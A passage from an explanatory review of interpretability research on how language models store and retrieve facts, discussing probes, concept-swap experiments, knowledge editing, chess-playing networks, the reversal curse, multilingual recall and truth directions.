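A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property. Barenholtz cites this work and Belinkov's 2022 article on probing classifiers to support the point that a successful probe isn't evidence that the model uses the information.

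The figures in the table come from a setting where BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the random control, so BERT may use this information slightly in that setting. The method tests only whether the layers after the removal use the information, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. When a removal does lower accuracy, the loss of the property may not be the cause, because the deleted directions may also carry other information that tends to occur with it.

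The AI critic Marcus raised this gap between correlation and use in an early criticism of Gurnee and Tegmark. In *muddles about models*, he had little doubt about their results but rejected their argument, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He was responding to a version of the abstract that referred to "literal world models". The later wording about "basic ingredients" is a weaker claim, and Gurnee and Tegmark now say they conjecture, but don't show, that these representations are part of a causal world model.

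"Language Models Represent Space and Time" offers some evidence that the model uses the information a probe reads. The researchers searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found several that track location or date across different kinds of names. These neurons developed without any labels for coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers fixed one of the date neurons at different values while the model completed prompts saying that a work "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

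They also set two space neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most for each neuron. For one neuron, all ten came from descriptions of climate or temperature, often in the tropics. For the other, the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. In a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its normal value.

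The neurons therefore affect what the model predicts about places. These effects are better evidence of use than any $R^2$, and Barenholtz's analysis doesn't cover these neurons. But the effects fit a model that uses regions at least as well as one that uses coordinates, because a neuron for "tropical" and a neuron for "European" would have the same effects and would also correlate with latitude. The lists also contain only the worst cases, so they don't show how much the neurons matter in general.

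### When a probe finds the right answer and the model doesn't

A probe may sometimes do better than the model itself, because the model may fail to use information in its activations. The linear classifier did better in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, who call this hidden knowledge.

For each question, they collected the model's single most likely answer (choosing the top token at each step) and 1,000 random samples. They added the correct answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions, and had another language model mark every answer as right or wrong. They then compared the classifier with three scores based on the model's outputs:

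- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for length, since every extra token lowers it
- the probability of "True" when the model has to judge whether the answer is correct

By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score $T$ beats every external score $S$ by more than a margin $\Delta$:

$$\overline{K}(T) > \max_S \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

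Here $\overline{K}$ is the average fraction of answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The measured gap could shrink if someone found a better external score. The classifier also had the advantage of training on about 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the three external scores needed no training.

The knowledge of individual facts must still come mostly from the model. The classifier was trained on different questions, so it could not have memorized who wrote a particular book in the test set. If it ranks the right author above several plausible wrong ones, the activations must contain something that links the author to the book. The classifier learned a rule for recognizing this link from the marked answers, and the model may not apply such a rule when it answers.

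However, the rule the classifier learns may not depend on the facts. Famous authors may be the correct answer more often than obscure ones, and a classifier could learn to prefer them. A baseline like Barenholtz's could test this by training the same classifier on static vectors for the question and the answer. If it did nearly as well, much of the hidden knowledge would be general association.

The classifier's task is also easier than the model's in one respect, because it reads activations from a run in which the text already contains the candidate answer. In that run, the model only has to recognize the answer, much as many people can't recall the capital of Kazakhstan but would pick out Astana from a list. This helps explain the cases in which the classifier's top-ranked answer was correct even though the model had never produced it. It doesn't explain the whole gap, since the "True"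 score is also computed with the candidate in the text and still did worse than the classifier.

Hidden knowledge has some practical value. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's single most likely answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy could improve by a further 40% if the correct answers appeared among the samples, but for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

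Hernandez and colleagues' linear map gives a second example. It often recovered the true capital when GPT-J repeated a false one, and it avoids some of these problems because it didn't need answers marked as right or wrong. The prompt had pushed GPT-J towards the wrong answer, though, which wasn't the case in Gekhman and colleagues' study. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, although their definition averages over many, so their results don't show whether the classifier would still prefer the right answer if the question were reworded.

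## Whether one representation of a country serves many questions

A probe reads one property at a time, so accurate probes for a country's latitude and main language don't show whether the model gets both from one representation of the country or computes them separately. To find out, a researcher has to change the representation and check whether the model's answers to several questions change. The result also bears on whether the model has a world model, depending on how that term is defined.

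### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model in cognitive science goes back to Kenneth Craik's suggestion that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a world model usually represents the state of an environment and predicts how actions will change it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, review these uses and propose a more modest definition that researchers can test on activations. It requires a network to represent the state of the world, but not to predict the effects of actions.

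Their definition splits the network in two. The function $f_1$ turns an input into activations, and $f_2$ turns the activations into an output. The input is itself an observation $\alpha(w)$ of some state of the world $w$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are simple functions $\varphi_1$, from the world to $M$, and $g$, from the activations to $M$, such that

$$\varphi_1(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

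For a country's latitude, $\varphi_1$ would look up the country in an atlas and $g$ would be a linear probe. The equation means that both give the same answer, at least approximately. The functions have to be simple because a complicated enough $g$ could compute the latitude by itself.

Li and colleagues add several conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can get the same information directly from the input.
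- It is emergent if no equally simple function can get it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would force the network to represent it.
- It is causal if it predicts some aspect of the output, even when researchers change the activations. It is causally complete if it determines the whole output.
- It is local if all this holds only for some kinds of input. They speculate that a local model is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

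They mention Gurnee and Tegmark's coordinates as a case where more work is needed to show that the model is learned, because statistics about which words occur together already contain some geography. Barenholtz later confirmed this with static vectors.

Accurate behaviour isn't enough to meet the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Other researchers define world models by behaviour.

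Some of what a lens shows for "The capital of France is" fails these conditions. An activation that merely identifies France isn't learned in this sense, because the word "France" is in the prompt. "Paris" in the last layer isn't emergent, because it is also the output. The causal condition is more useful here, and it extends naturally to several questions. Let $z$ be the activation, and for each question $q$ let $h_q$ pick out the model's answer. A single representation of the country would satisfy

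$$h_q\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_q\big(g(z)\big) \quad \text{for every } q$$

The function $\varphi_q$ maps a country to the right answer to question $q$, such as its capital or language, and $g$ is the same for all questions. If we edit the activation so that $g$ gives "China" instead of "France", the model's answers for the capital, language and continent should all change. If the model used three unrelated mechanisms for France, we would not expect one edit to change all three answers.

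### Exchanging France for China

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens vectors, the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to individual tokens. Let $h$ be the activation, and let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for France and China. The swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha\, V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

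The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ computes how much of each vector the activation contains, allowing for the overlap between them. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts, and $\alpha$, normally 1, sets the strength of the swap. The part of the activation outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

Suppose the France vector is (1, 0, 0), the China vector is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (4, 1, 7). The activation contains 4 times the France vector and 1 times the China vector, so swapping those amounts produces (1, 4, 7). Double strength makes the change twice as large and produces (−2, 7, 7), which overshoots an exact swap.

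Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, at every token position and across a band of intermediate layers, to three prompts: "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model then answered with the capital, language and continent of China. Since the edit was identical each time, the wording of the prompt must have determined which fact about China the model gave.

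A repeat of the test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs of items per question and 192 swaps in total. A swap counted as a success if the answer for the new item became the model's top answer. This happened in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

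The failures were concentrated among items whose J-lens vector was only weakly present before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures on number words. The model may calculate with small numbers without using these representations, or it may represent the numbers in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the corresponding tokens.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If an activation contains 4 units of France and 1 of China, the swap moves 3 units. If it contains 1.2 units of France and 1 of China, the swap moves only 0.2 and leaves the activation almost unchanged. A failed swap on a weakly present item is therefore little evidence about whether the model has a shared representation of that item.

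The successes also have more than one possible explanation. The J-lens vector for China might work as a label that later layers use to look up facts. Or it might contain a little of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", and the question selects one of them. A single swap would then change all three answers because it inserted three associations at once. This would resemble the toy sum in which the heads that read "France" promote both "Paris" and "euro".

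### Intermediate steps that the prompt doesn't name

Two-hop questions help distinguish these explanations. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

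If the ant vector worked only because it contained some "6", swapping it should have taken effect at the same depth as swapping the answer vectors. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the median case. This favours the label explanation, since the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". However, the comparison covers only two-hop questions, and the associations could still play a part when the prompt names France outright.

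These experiments used directions from the lens, so they don't show how much of the model's full representation of a concept lies along such directions. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can reach with positive weights. They limit the number of vectors because a model has more vocabulary tokens than its activations have dimensions, so without a limit, some combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

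They then built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts with each part.

| What the researchers exchanged | Swaps that produced the expected answer |
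|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part (about 10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder had most of its effect by changing the J-space part in later layers. So for these questions, the model's answers depend mostly on a small part of its representation of China.

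The comparison partly favours the J-space by design. Its vectors are the directions with the strongest average effect on particular output tokens, so a change along them should affect the output more than a change of the same size in other directions. But the vector for China is chosen for its effect on the word "China", which doesn't guarantee that it will make the model answer a question about China correctly.

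The weights provide some evidence of how one vector could serve many questions. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced about ten times the output of random directions, while individual neurons' output directions produced about the same as random ones. They also found a small set of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions unusually faithfully. The MLP measurement is approximate, because an MLP's response to one direction depends on what else is present in a real activation.

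### Questions that don't use it

Another experiment shows that a model can use one representation to answer several questions without using it for others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never names the language, followed by various tasks. They swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
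|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap almost every time, but the swap mostly didn't affect the last two tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence in a readout doesn't show that the model is using it.

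The researchers conclude that the model can continue a text in Spanish without using the J-space. However, they made the swap only at the question, so the activations at the passage still represented Spanish, and the continuation may have drawn on those. Either way, the language name that controls the answer about currency doesn't control the language the model writes in. A single representation of Spanish that served every purpose would control both.

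### Does recalling a capital need the J-space?

Anthropic says in its summary of the research that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The summary also says that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. These statements seem to conflict, since the capital of France is a simple fact.

The evidence for the second statement comes from ablation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the activation at every token position in a band of layers. They kept any vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning and not just delete its answer. For "The capital of France is", this rule would keep the vector for "Paris" but could remove the one for "France".

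Even the heaviest version, which covered the widest band of layers, barely affected grammar judgments, sentiment classification, finding answers in a given text, or the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. But it reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores on translation, summaries, analogies and TriviaQA (trivia questions without answer options) fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

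A swap tests whether replacing a vector can change the answer, while an ablation tests whether the model can still answer correctly without it, so the two statements can both be true. Suppose "Paris" gets 2 points from information outside the J-space and 3 points through the J-lens vector for France, while "Beijing" gets none. Removing the vector leaves "Paris" ahead by 2 to 0. Replacing it with the China vector gives the 3 points to "Beijing", which then wins by 3 to 2.

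The same arithmetic could explain why some swaps work only at double strength. If "Paris" had 4 points from outside the J-space, an ordinary swap would leave it ahead, 4 to 3. A double swap would subtract another 3 from "Paris" and raise "Beijing" to 6, putting "Beijing" ahead, 6 to 1. The 25 additional successes at double strength are therefore poor evidence that the J-space normally determines the answer.

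Geva and colleagues describe a good candidate for the other route. In the models they studied, attention heads extract the capital from the enriched vector at the country's name, and nothing in that process requires a J-lens vector. A model could recall a single fact this way, whereas a two-hop question requires it to pass an intermediate result to whichever mechanism the question calls for. Gurnee and colleagues draw a similar line between automatic and flexible processing, but say they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

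The evidence that simple recall survives ablation is also mixed. MMLU only requires the model to recognize the right answer among several options, but TriviaQA requires the model to produce it, and scores on TriviaQA dropped sharply. "The capital of France is" also offers no options, but it is much easier than most trivia questions and names its subject, which trivia questions often only describe. A fair test would ablate the J-space on one-step prompts about capitals, languages and currencies, and compare well-known countries with obscure ones.

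### Replications and criticism

The swap of France and China has worked outside Anthropic. *JLence*, which reimplements the method from its published description, tested Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One France-to-China swap shifted the capital, language, continent and currency. A control failed on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but held on the 7-billion-parameter one, so the evidence from the smallest model is weak.

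Neuronpedia offers J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and that they had to select fewer layers to get the desired result. Anyone who adjusts the layers by hand until "Beijing" appears will overestimate how reliably the swap works. A convincing replication would choose the layers on one set of countries and test them on another.

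The J-lens did poorly in an informal test on GPT-2, one of the oldest models. It ranked the correct answer in the thousands through most of the layers and did worse than the logit lens throughout. The test used at most 150 sequences of text, compared with a thousand in the original, but ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may be too small to have such representations, or the method may not suit it. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

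Anthropic also invited commentaries from outside researchers (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), including one by Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the J-space picks out something significant in models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are in. Much of the other criticism concerns consciousness. For example, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That objection doesn't apply to the swaps, because their predictions can be wrong and often were.

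Gurnee and colleagues raise a more relevant limitation, that the lens lists active concepts without showing how they relate to each other. A list containing "France", "Germany" and "capital" doesn't show which country the question is about. A model of the world would have to represent such relations somehow, and swapping one name for another doesn't test for them.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

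Swapping the country changes every answer at once, so it can't show how the facts about one place are organized. The opposite experiment is to try to change a single fact, for example so that the model outputs "Asia" for Paris's continent but still outputs "France" for its country.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this, *RAVEL*, which includes cities and attributes such as their country, continent and language. The experimenter copies part of the activation at one city's name into a run about another city. If the part copied from Tokyo to Paris represents only the continent, the model should output "Asia" for Paris's continent but still output "France" and "French" for its country and language.

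The benchmark measures how often the targeted answer changes as intended and how often the other answers stay the same, then averages the two. Both measures are necessary because copying the whole vector would change nearly all the answers, scoring close to 100% on the first and close to 0% on the second, for an average of about 50%.

In Llama-2-7B, the best method was a form of distributed alignment search. It learns to rotate the activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates changes one attribute without changing the others. Some related attributes, such as a city's country and language, were still hard to separate.

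Methods that find features without such supervision have done much worse. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether changing the features of four sparse autoencoders could change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. The features did not reliably match neurons, and none performed nearly as well as distributed alignment search. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL in a broader benchmark, *MIB*, and again found that the supervised method did best and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

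Both results fit a model that retrieves several attributes from a name and stores them in partly separate directions. Replacing the country before this retrieval would change all the attributes, while editing one direction afterwards would change only one. But editing a single direction can leave the model representing Paris as being in both France and Asia. If the model worked out the continent from the country, this contradiction shouldn't remain unless the edit came after that step. The separable attributes therefore seem to be stored independently, so changing one doesn't update the others.

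The supervised method may also exaggerate how separate the attributes are. It is trained to find coordinates that change one answer without changing the others, so it could find a combination that never varies independently when the model processes ordinary text.

### What follows from an edited fact

Editing the weights raises a related problem, because changing one fact should change some others. One ROME edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris. In a coherent picture of the world, the Space Needle would then also be in France, and people near it would mostly speak French, but its height would stay the same.

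Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits. One edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, which should also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Other tests combine the new fact with one the model already has, refer to the subject by another name, or check that unrelated facts about the subject stay the same. The main editing methods failed to update the related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

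Questions with several steps expose the same weakness. To test edited models, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) created MQuAKE, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues later used to study multi-hop recall. The edited models could repeat the new facts accurately but failed badly on questions that depended on them.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that an edit was more likely to carry over to a related fact when the gradients of the two facts pointed in similar directions. A fact's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that fact more likely. So whether an edit spreads depends on whether the two facts share parameters, which may have little to do with whether one logically follows from the other.

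The unedited model could still have a shared representation despite these failures, because ROME doesn't require the new value vector to represent a building in Paris the way the model normally would. The France–China swap inserts a direction that the model already uses, so it isn't surprising that more answers change with it. The results from stating the new fact in the prompt support this explanation, since a model can often draw the right conclusions when it gets the information in the usual way.

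The failures do rule out a model that stores each fact once and derives all its consequences when someone asks, because editing a fact in such a model would also change its consequences. Models seem to store many consequences separately, which would make sense if the training text states both that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States.

### Board games, where the true state is known

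There is no complete list of the facts that a model of France should get right. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine the state of the board after any sequence of moves. Earlier studies trained networks on the move lists of Othello games and found that linear probes could read the board from the networks' activations. Some also edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, and reported that the network's next moves changed accordingly. Later work described what this kind of network had learned as a collection of separate heuristics.

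Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks, each with the GPT-2 architecture and 86 million parameters. They varied the training objective and the training games, which were either random or played by people and chess engines. They call a network sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. They looked for failures by playing each network against an opponent that always makes legal moves but picks the ones most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

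None of the networks was sound. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But against this opponent, even the best network trained on random games made an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games did so in about 39%. When the game opened with 30 random moves by each side, its failure rate rose to 86%, so it had apparently learned to handle the positions that people usually reach. Many networks also became very unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules don't depend on a game's length.

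Balogh and Jelasity also asked whether the networks use the board that a probe can read. Three results suggest that in most cases they don't:

- An opponent that tried to make the probe misread the board was often no better at provoking illegal moves than one that played at random.
- Training a network to predict the board as well as the next move made almost no difference to its soundness.
- For networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The probe usually had a board that ruled the move out, and the network played it anyway.

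They also compared the change in the last layer's activation that would most improve the probe's prediction with the change that would most improve the next-move prediction, and found the two nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence for networks trained to predict the move actually played, because once such a network has ruled out the illegal moves, most of its remaining error is about which legal move the player chose, and a more accurate representation of the board may not help with that.

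All these probes read the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move. The network could have used a representation of the board in earlier layers that leaves only traces in the last one, much as a language model may use "France" before "Paris" becomes dominant. The Othello experiments that found a causal role for the board representation changed activations in earlier layers, so the two sets of results may not conflict. But the evidence from the illegal moves doesn't depend on which layer the probe reads. It shows that a network can look almost perfect on typical games without having learned the rules. A language model tested only on familiar questions about France could look just as good for a similar reason.

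## Whether the representation stays the same when the context changes

Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks looked reliable until an opponent steered them into unusual positions. Researchers can similarly test a language model by keeping France and its capital fixed and changing the surrounding text. The model might output another city while its activations still contain "Paris", or it might output "Paris" every time but use different components to produce it.

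### Other wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. It adds paraphrases to fill-in-the-blank sentences like those Petroni and colleagues used. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised the benchmark and kept only relations with one correct answer per subject, which is normally true of capitals.

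A simple consistency score is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If five wordings produce "Paris" four times and "Lyon" once, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the score is 60%. A model that outputs "Lyon" all five times scores 100%, so consistency alone isn't evidence of knowledge. The revised benchmark also restricts answers to a list of candidates. This prevents a model from being scored as inconsistent just because it continues one wording with "a" or "the", but the score no longer describes what the model would output without the list.

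When a rewording changes the answer, the model may still be recalling the fact in the same way. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used the same two attention heads whether "capital" came before or after the country, but the country-first wording made the model rank "located" above any name. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps for capitals worked about equally well with four templates. So in these older models, rewording probably affected the mechanism for recalling capitals less than it affected the answers.

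Some later researchers worry less about wording. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) treat a correct completion as a sign of knowledge, partly because they think language models are often consistent. They were judging the models of the time, so their view doesn't show how often current models still fail on obscure facts.

### The same fact in reverse

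"France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" state the same fact, so a model that stored the fact itself could name the capital given the country, or the country given the capital. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models often can't do both. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could have seen these facts before. They trained models on sentences in one order only, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description, the trained models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

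If a model learns to predict each word from the words before it, these sentences train it only to predict the film from Daphne Barrington's name. The outcome also depends on the training objective. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on one reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in text, scored about 80%. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

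Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the reversal curse persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare even in a corpus that large. If one in ten mentions of a capital puts the city before the country, a capital with 100 mentions will almost certainly appear in both orders, but one with 10 mentions has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of never appearing before its country. Their remedy is to train on reversed text as well, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

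These results are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have probably been trained on more facts stated in both directions. The training text certainly states France's capital in both directions, so a model could have learned each one separately. A correct completion of "Paris is the capital of" is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one stored fact for both.

### The same fact in another language

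Fierro and colleagues asked which steps of recall a model shares between languages. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models with the same basic design as GPT-2, and mT5, which has a separate network for reading the input. Their main method was patching, in which they took the activation at the final token of an English prompt and put it into a run on another prompt, at the same layer. The table gives their examples, each with the output that reveals what the vector contained at a certain stage.

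| Source of the vector | Prompt that receives it | Revealing output | What the vector already contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | The relation, but not the country |
| "France's capital is" | Spanish for "The official language of France is" | París | The relation, but not the output language |
| "France's capital is" | Spanish for "The capital of Germany is" | Berlin (in Spanish, "Berlín") | The output language, but not the answer |

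In XGLM and EuroLLM, the vector at the final token encoded the relation first, then the language, and then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the models represent the subject and the relation largely independently of language, but extract the answer in a language-specific way. This fits the "capital" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of which respond to the word in several languages.

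Even within one model, the components that extract the answer can differ by language. Attention heads did most of the extraction in English, as in Geva and colleagues' account, but MLPs at the final token did so in most other languages. The model can therefore produce "Paris" and its Russian equivalent from the same representation of France using partly different components.

The experiments probably overstate how much languages share, because Fierro and colleagues used only facts that the model completed correctly in the language concerned. This excludes facts that a model has learned in English but can't produce in Turkish, which would be the best evidence against a shared representation. They also always took the patched vector from English.

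The number of facts a model completed correctly also varied widely between languages. EuroLLM got 2,332 right in English but only 42 in Japanese and 31 in Persian, so Fierro and colleagues left Japanese and Persian out of their analysis of that model. Grammar may explain part of this gap. EuroLLM can only complete a sentence at its end, and Japanese sentences normally end with a verb, not with the answer. mT5, which can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, got 358 Japanese facts right.

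### A false capital in the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts in which the context contradicts the right answer. For example, they stated that Poland's capital is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They made nearly 63,000 such prompts by combining 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals.

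Pythia-1.4b produced the remembered capital in 43% of cases and the one stated in the prompt in 26%. It produced the remembered capital more often when the country was common in its training text, and the stated city less often when that city was common. As model size increased, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Yu and colleagues tested, models produced the remembered capital more often, and this tendency appeared first for common countries. France should therefore be among the hardest cases to override.

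To find out which heads decide between the two cities, Yu and colleagues measured how much each head adds to the logit of one city over the other. They then multiplied the output of a single head by a factor $\alpha$. If the head normally adds $c$ to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", the direct effect on that lead is

$$\Delta = (\alpha - 1)\,c$$

For one head in layer 15, they chose $\alpha = -0.7$. This raised the share of answers that gave the stated capital from 26% to 86% and cut the share that gave the remembered one to 4%. As in the Dallas experiments, a negative factor does more than switch a component off. It lowers the lead by $1.7c$ here, while switching the head off would lower it by $c$. The result therefore shows that changing one head can change which capital the model gives, but not that this head normally determines the answer.

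The reverse was harder, as strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, and it isn't a general switch between memory and context. When Yu and colleagues scaled it by the same factor on facts about other subjects, the model gave both kinds of answer less often and irrelevant answers more often.

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied the same conflict with 10,000 facts of many kinds. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the stated answer a higher score than the remembered one in 96% of cases. The paper treats following the statement as correct in one passage and as a factual error in another. Both make sense, because it's unclear from the prompt whether "Redefine" is an instruction to follow.

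The activations contain both answers. In early layers, the remembered answer's logit-lens score is highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the stated answer's is highest at "Google" itself. Attention heads then bring information about both to the final token. So a model that outputs the stated answer may still encode the remembered one, as Hernandez and colleagues also showed for GPT-J with their linear map.

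In GPT-2 small, two of the heads that favour the fact account for about 70% of all the head contributions against the stated answer. They attend to "Google", not to "iPhone", and they lower the logit of "Google" but have little effect on the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the stated answer by five, the share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. The model can therefore answer "Apple" without retrieving any more information about the iPhone.

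Yu and colleagues' most effective head promotes the remembered answer, while Ortu and colleagues' heads suppress the answer stated in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their wider range of subjects or the different form of the prompts might explain the difference. An instruction to redefine something may well engage different heads than a false statement followed by a question.

### Directions for true and false

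A change of context could also affect whether the model represents a statement as true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a representation in Llama-2 with simple statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". Patching led them to the end of the statement. When they copied activations from there, out of a run in which the statement was true and into one in which it was false, the model moved towards labelling it "TRUE". They then took the average activation of the true statements and subtracted the average of the false ones:

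$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Truth is hard to distinguish from word association in statements about cities, because the true ones pair closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", and the false ones pair words that aren't, such as "Paris" and "Poland". Negation separates the two. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still contains the associated pair.

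Suppose the activation represents truth with strength $s_t$ along one direction and association with strength $s_a$ along another, perpendicular to it. In affirmative statements the two agree, so $\theta$ points along $(s_t, s_a)$. In negated statements they disagree, and $\theta$ points along $(s_t, -s_a)$. The cosine of the angle between these directions is

$$\cos = \frac{s_t^2 - s_a^2}{s_t^2 + s_a^2}$$

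If the model represents only association, the direction that separates true city statements from false ones is opposite to the direction for their negations, and the cosine between them is −1. If association and truth are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular and the cosine is 0. If truth dominates, the directions align. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark observed opposite directions in early layers, perpendicular ones later, and aligned ones later still. They suggest association as one possible explanation for the misalignment.

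The same reasoning explains why truth probes can fail on sentences with "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained truth probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for affirmative statements. The probes were about 97% accurate on capitals, although one of the training sets overlapped heavily with the test set, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts. A score clearly below 50% means that the probes had picked up a real signal that gives the wrong answer under negation, as association does. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

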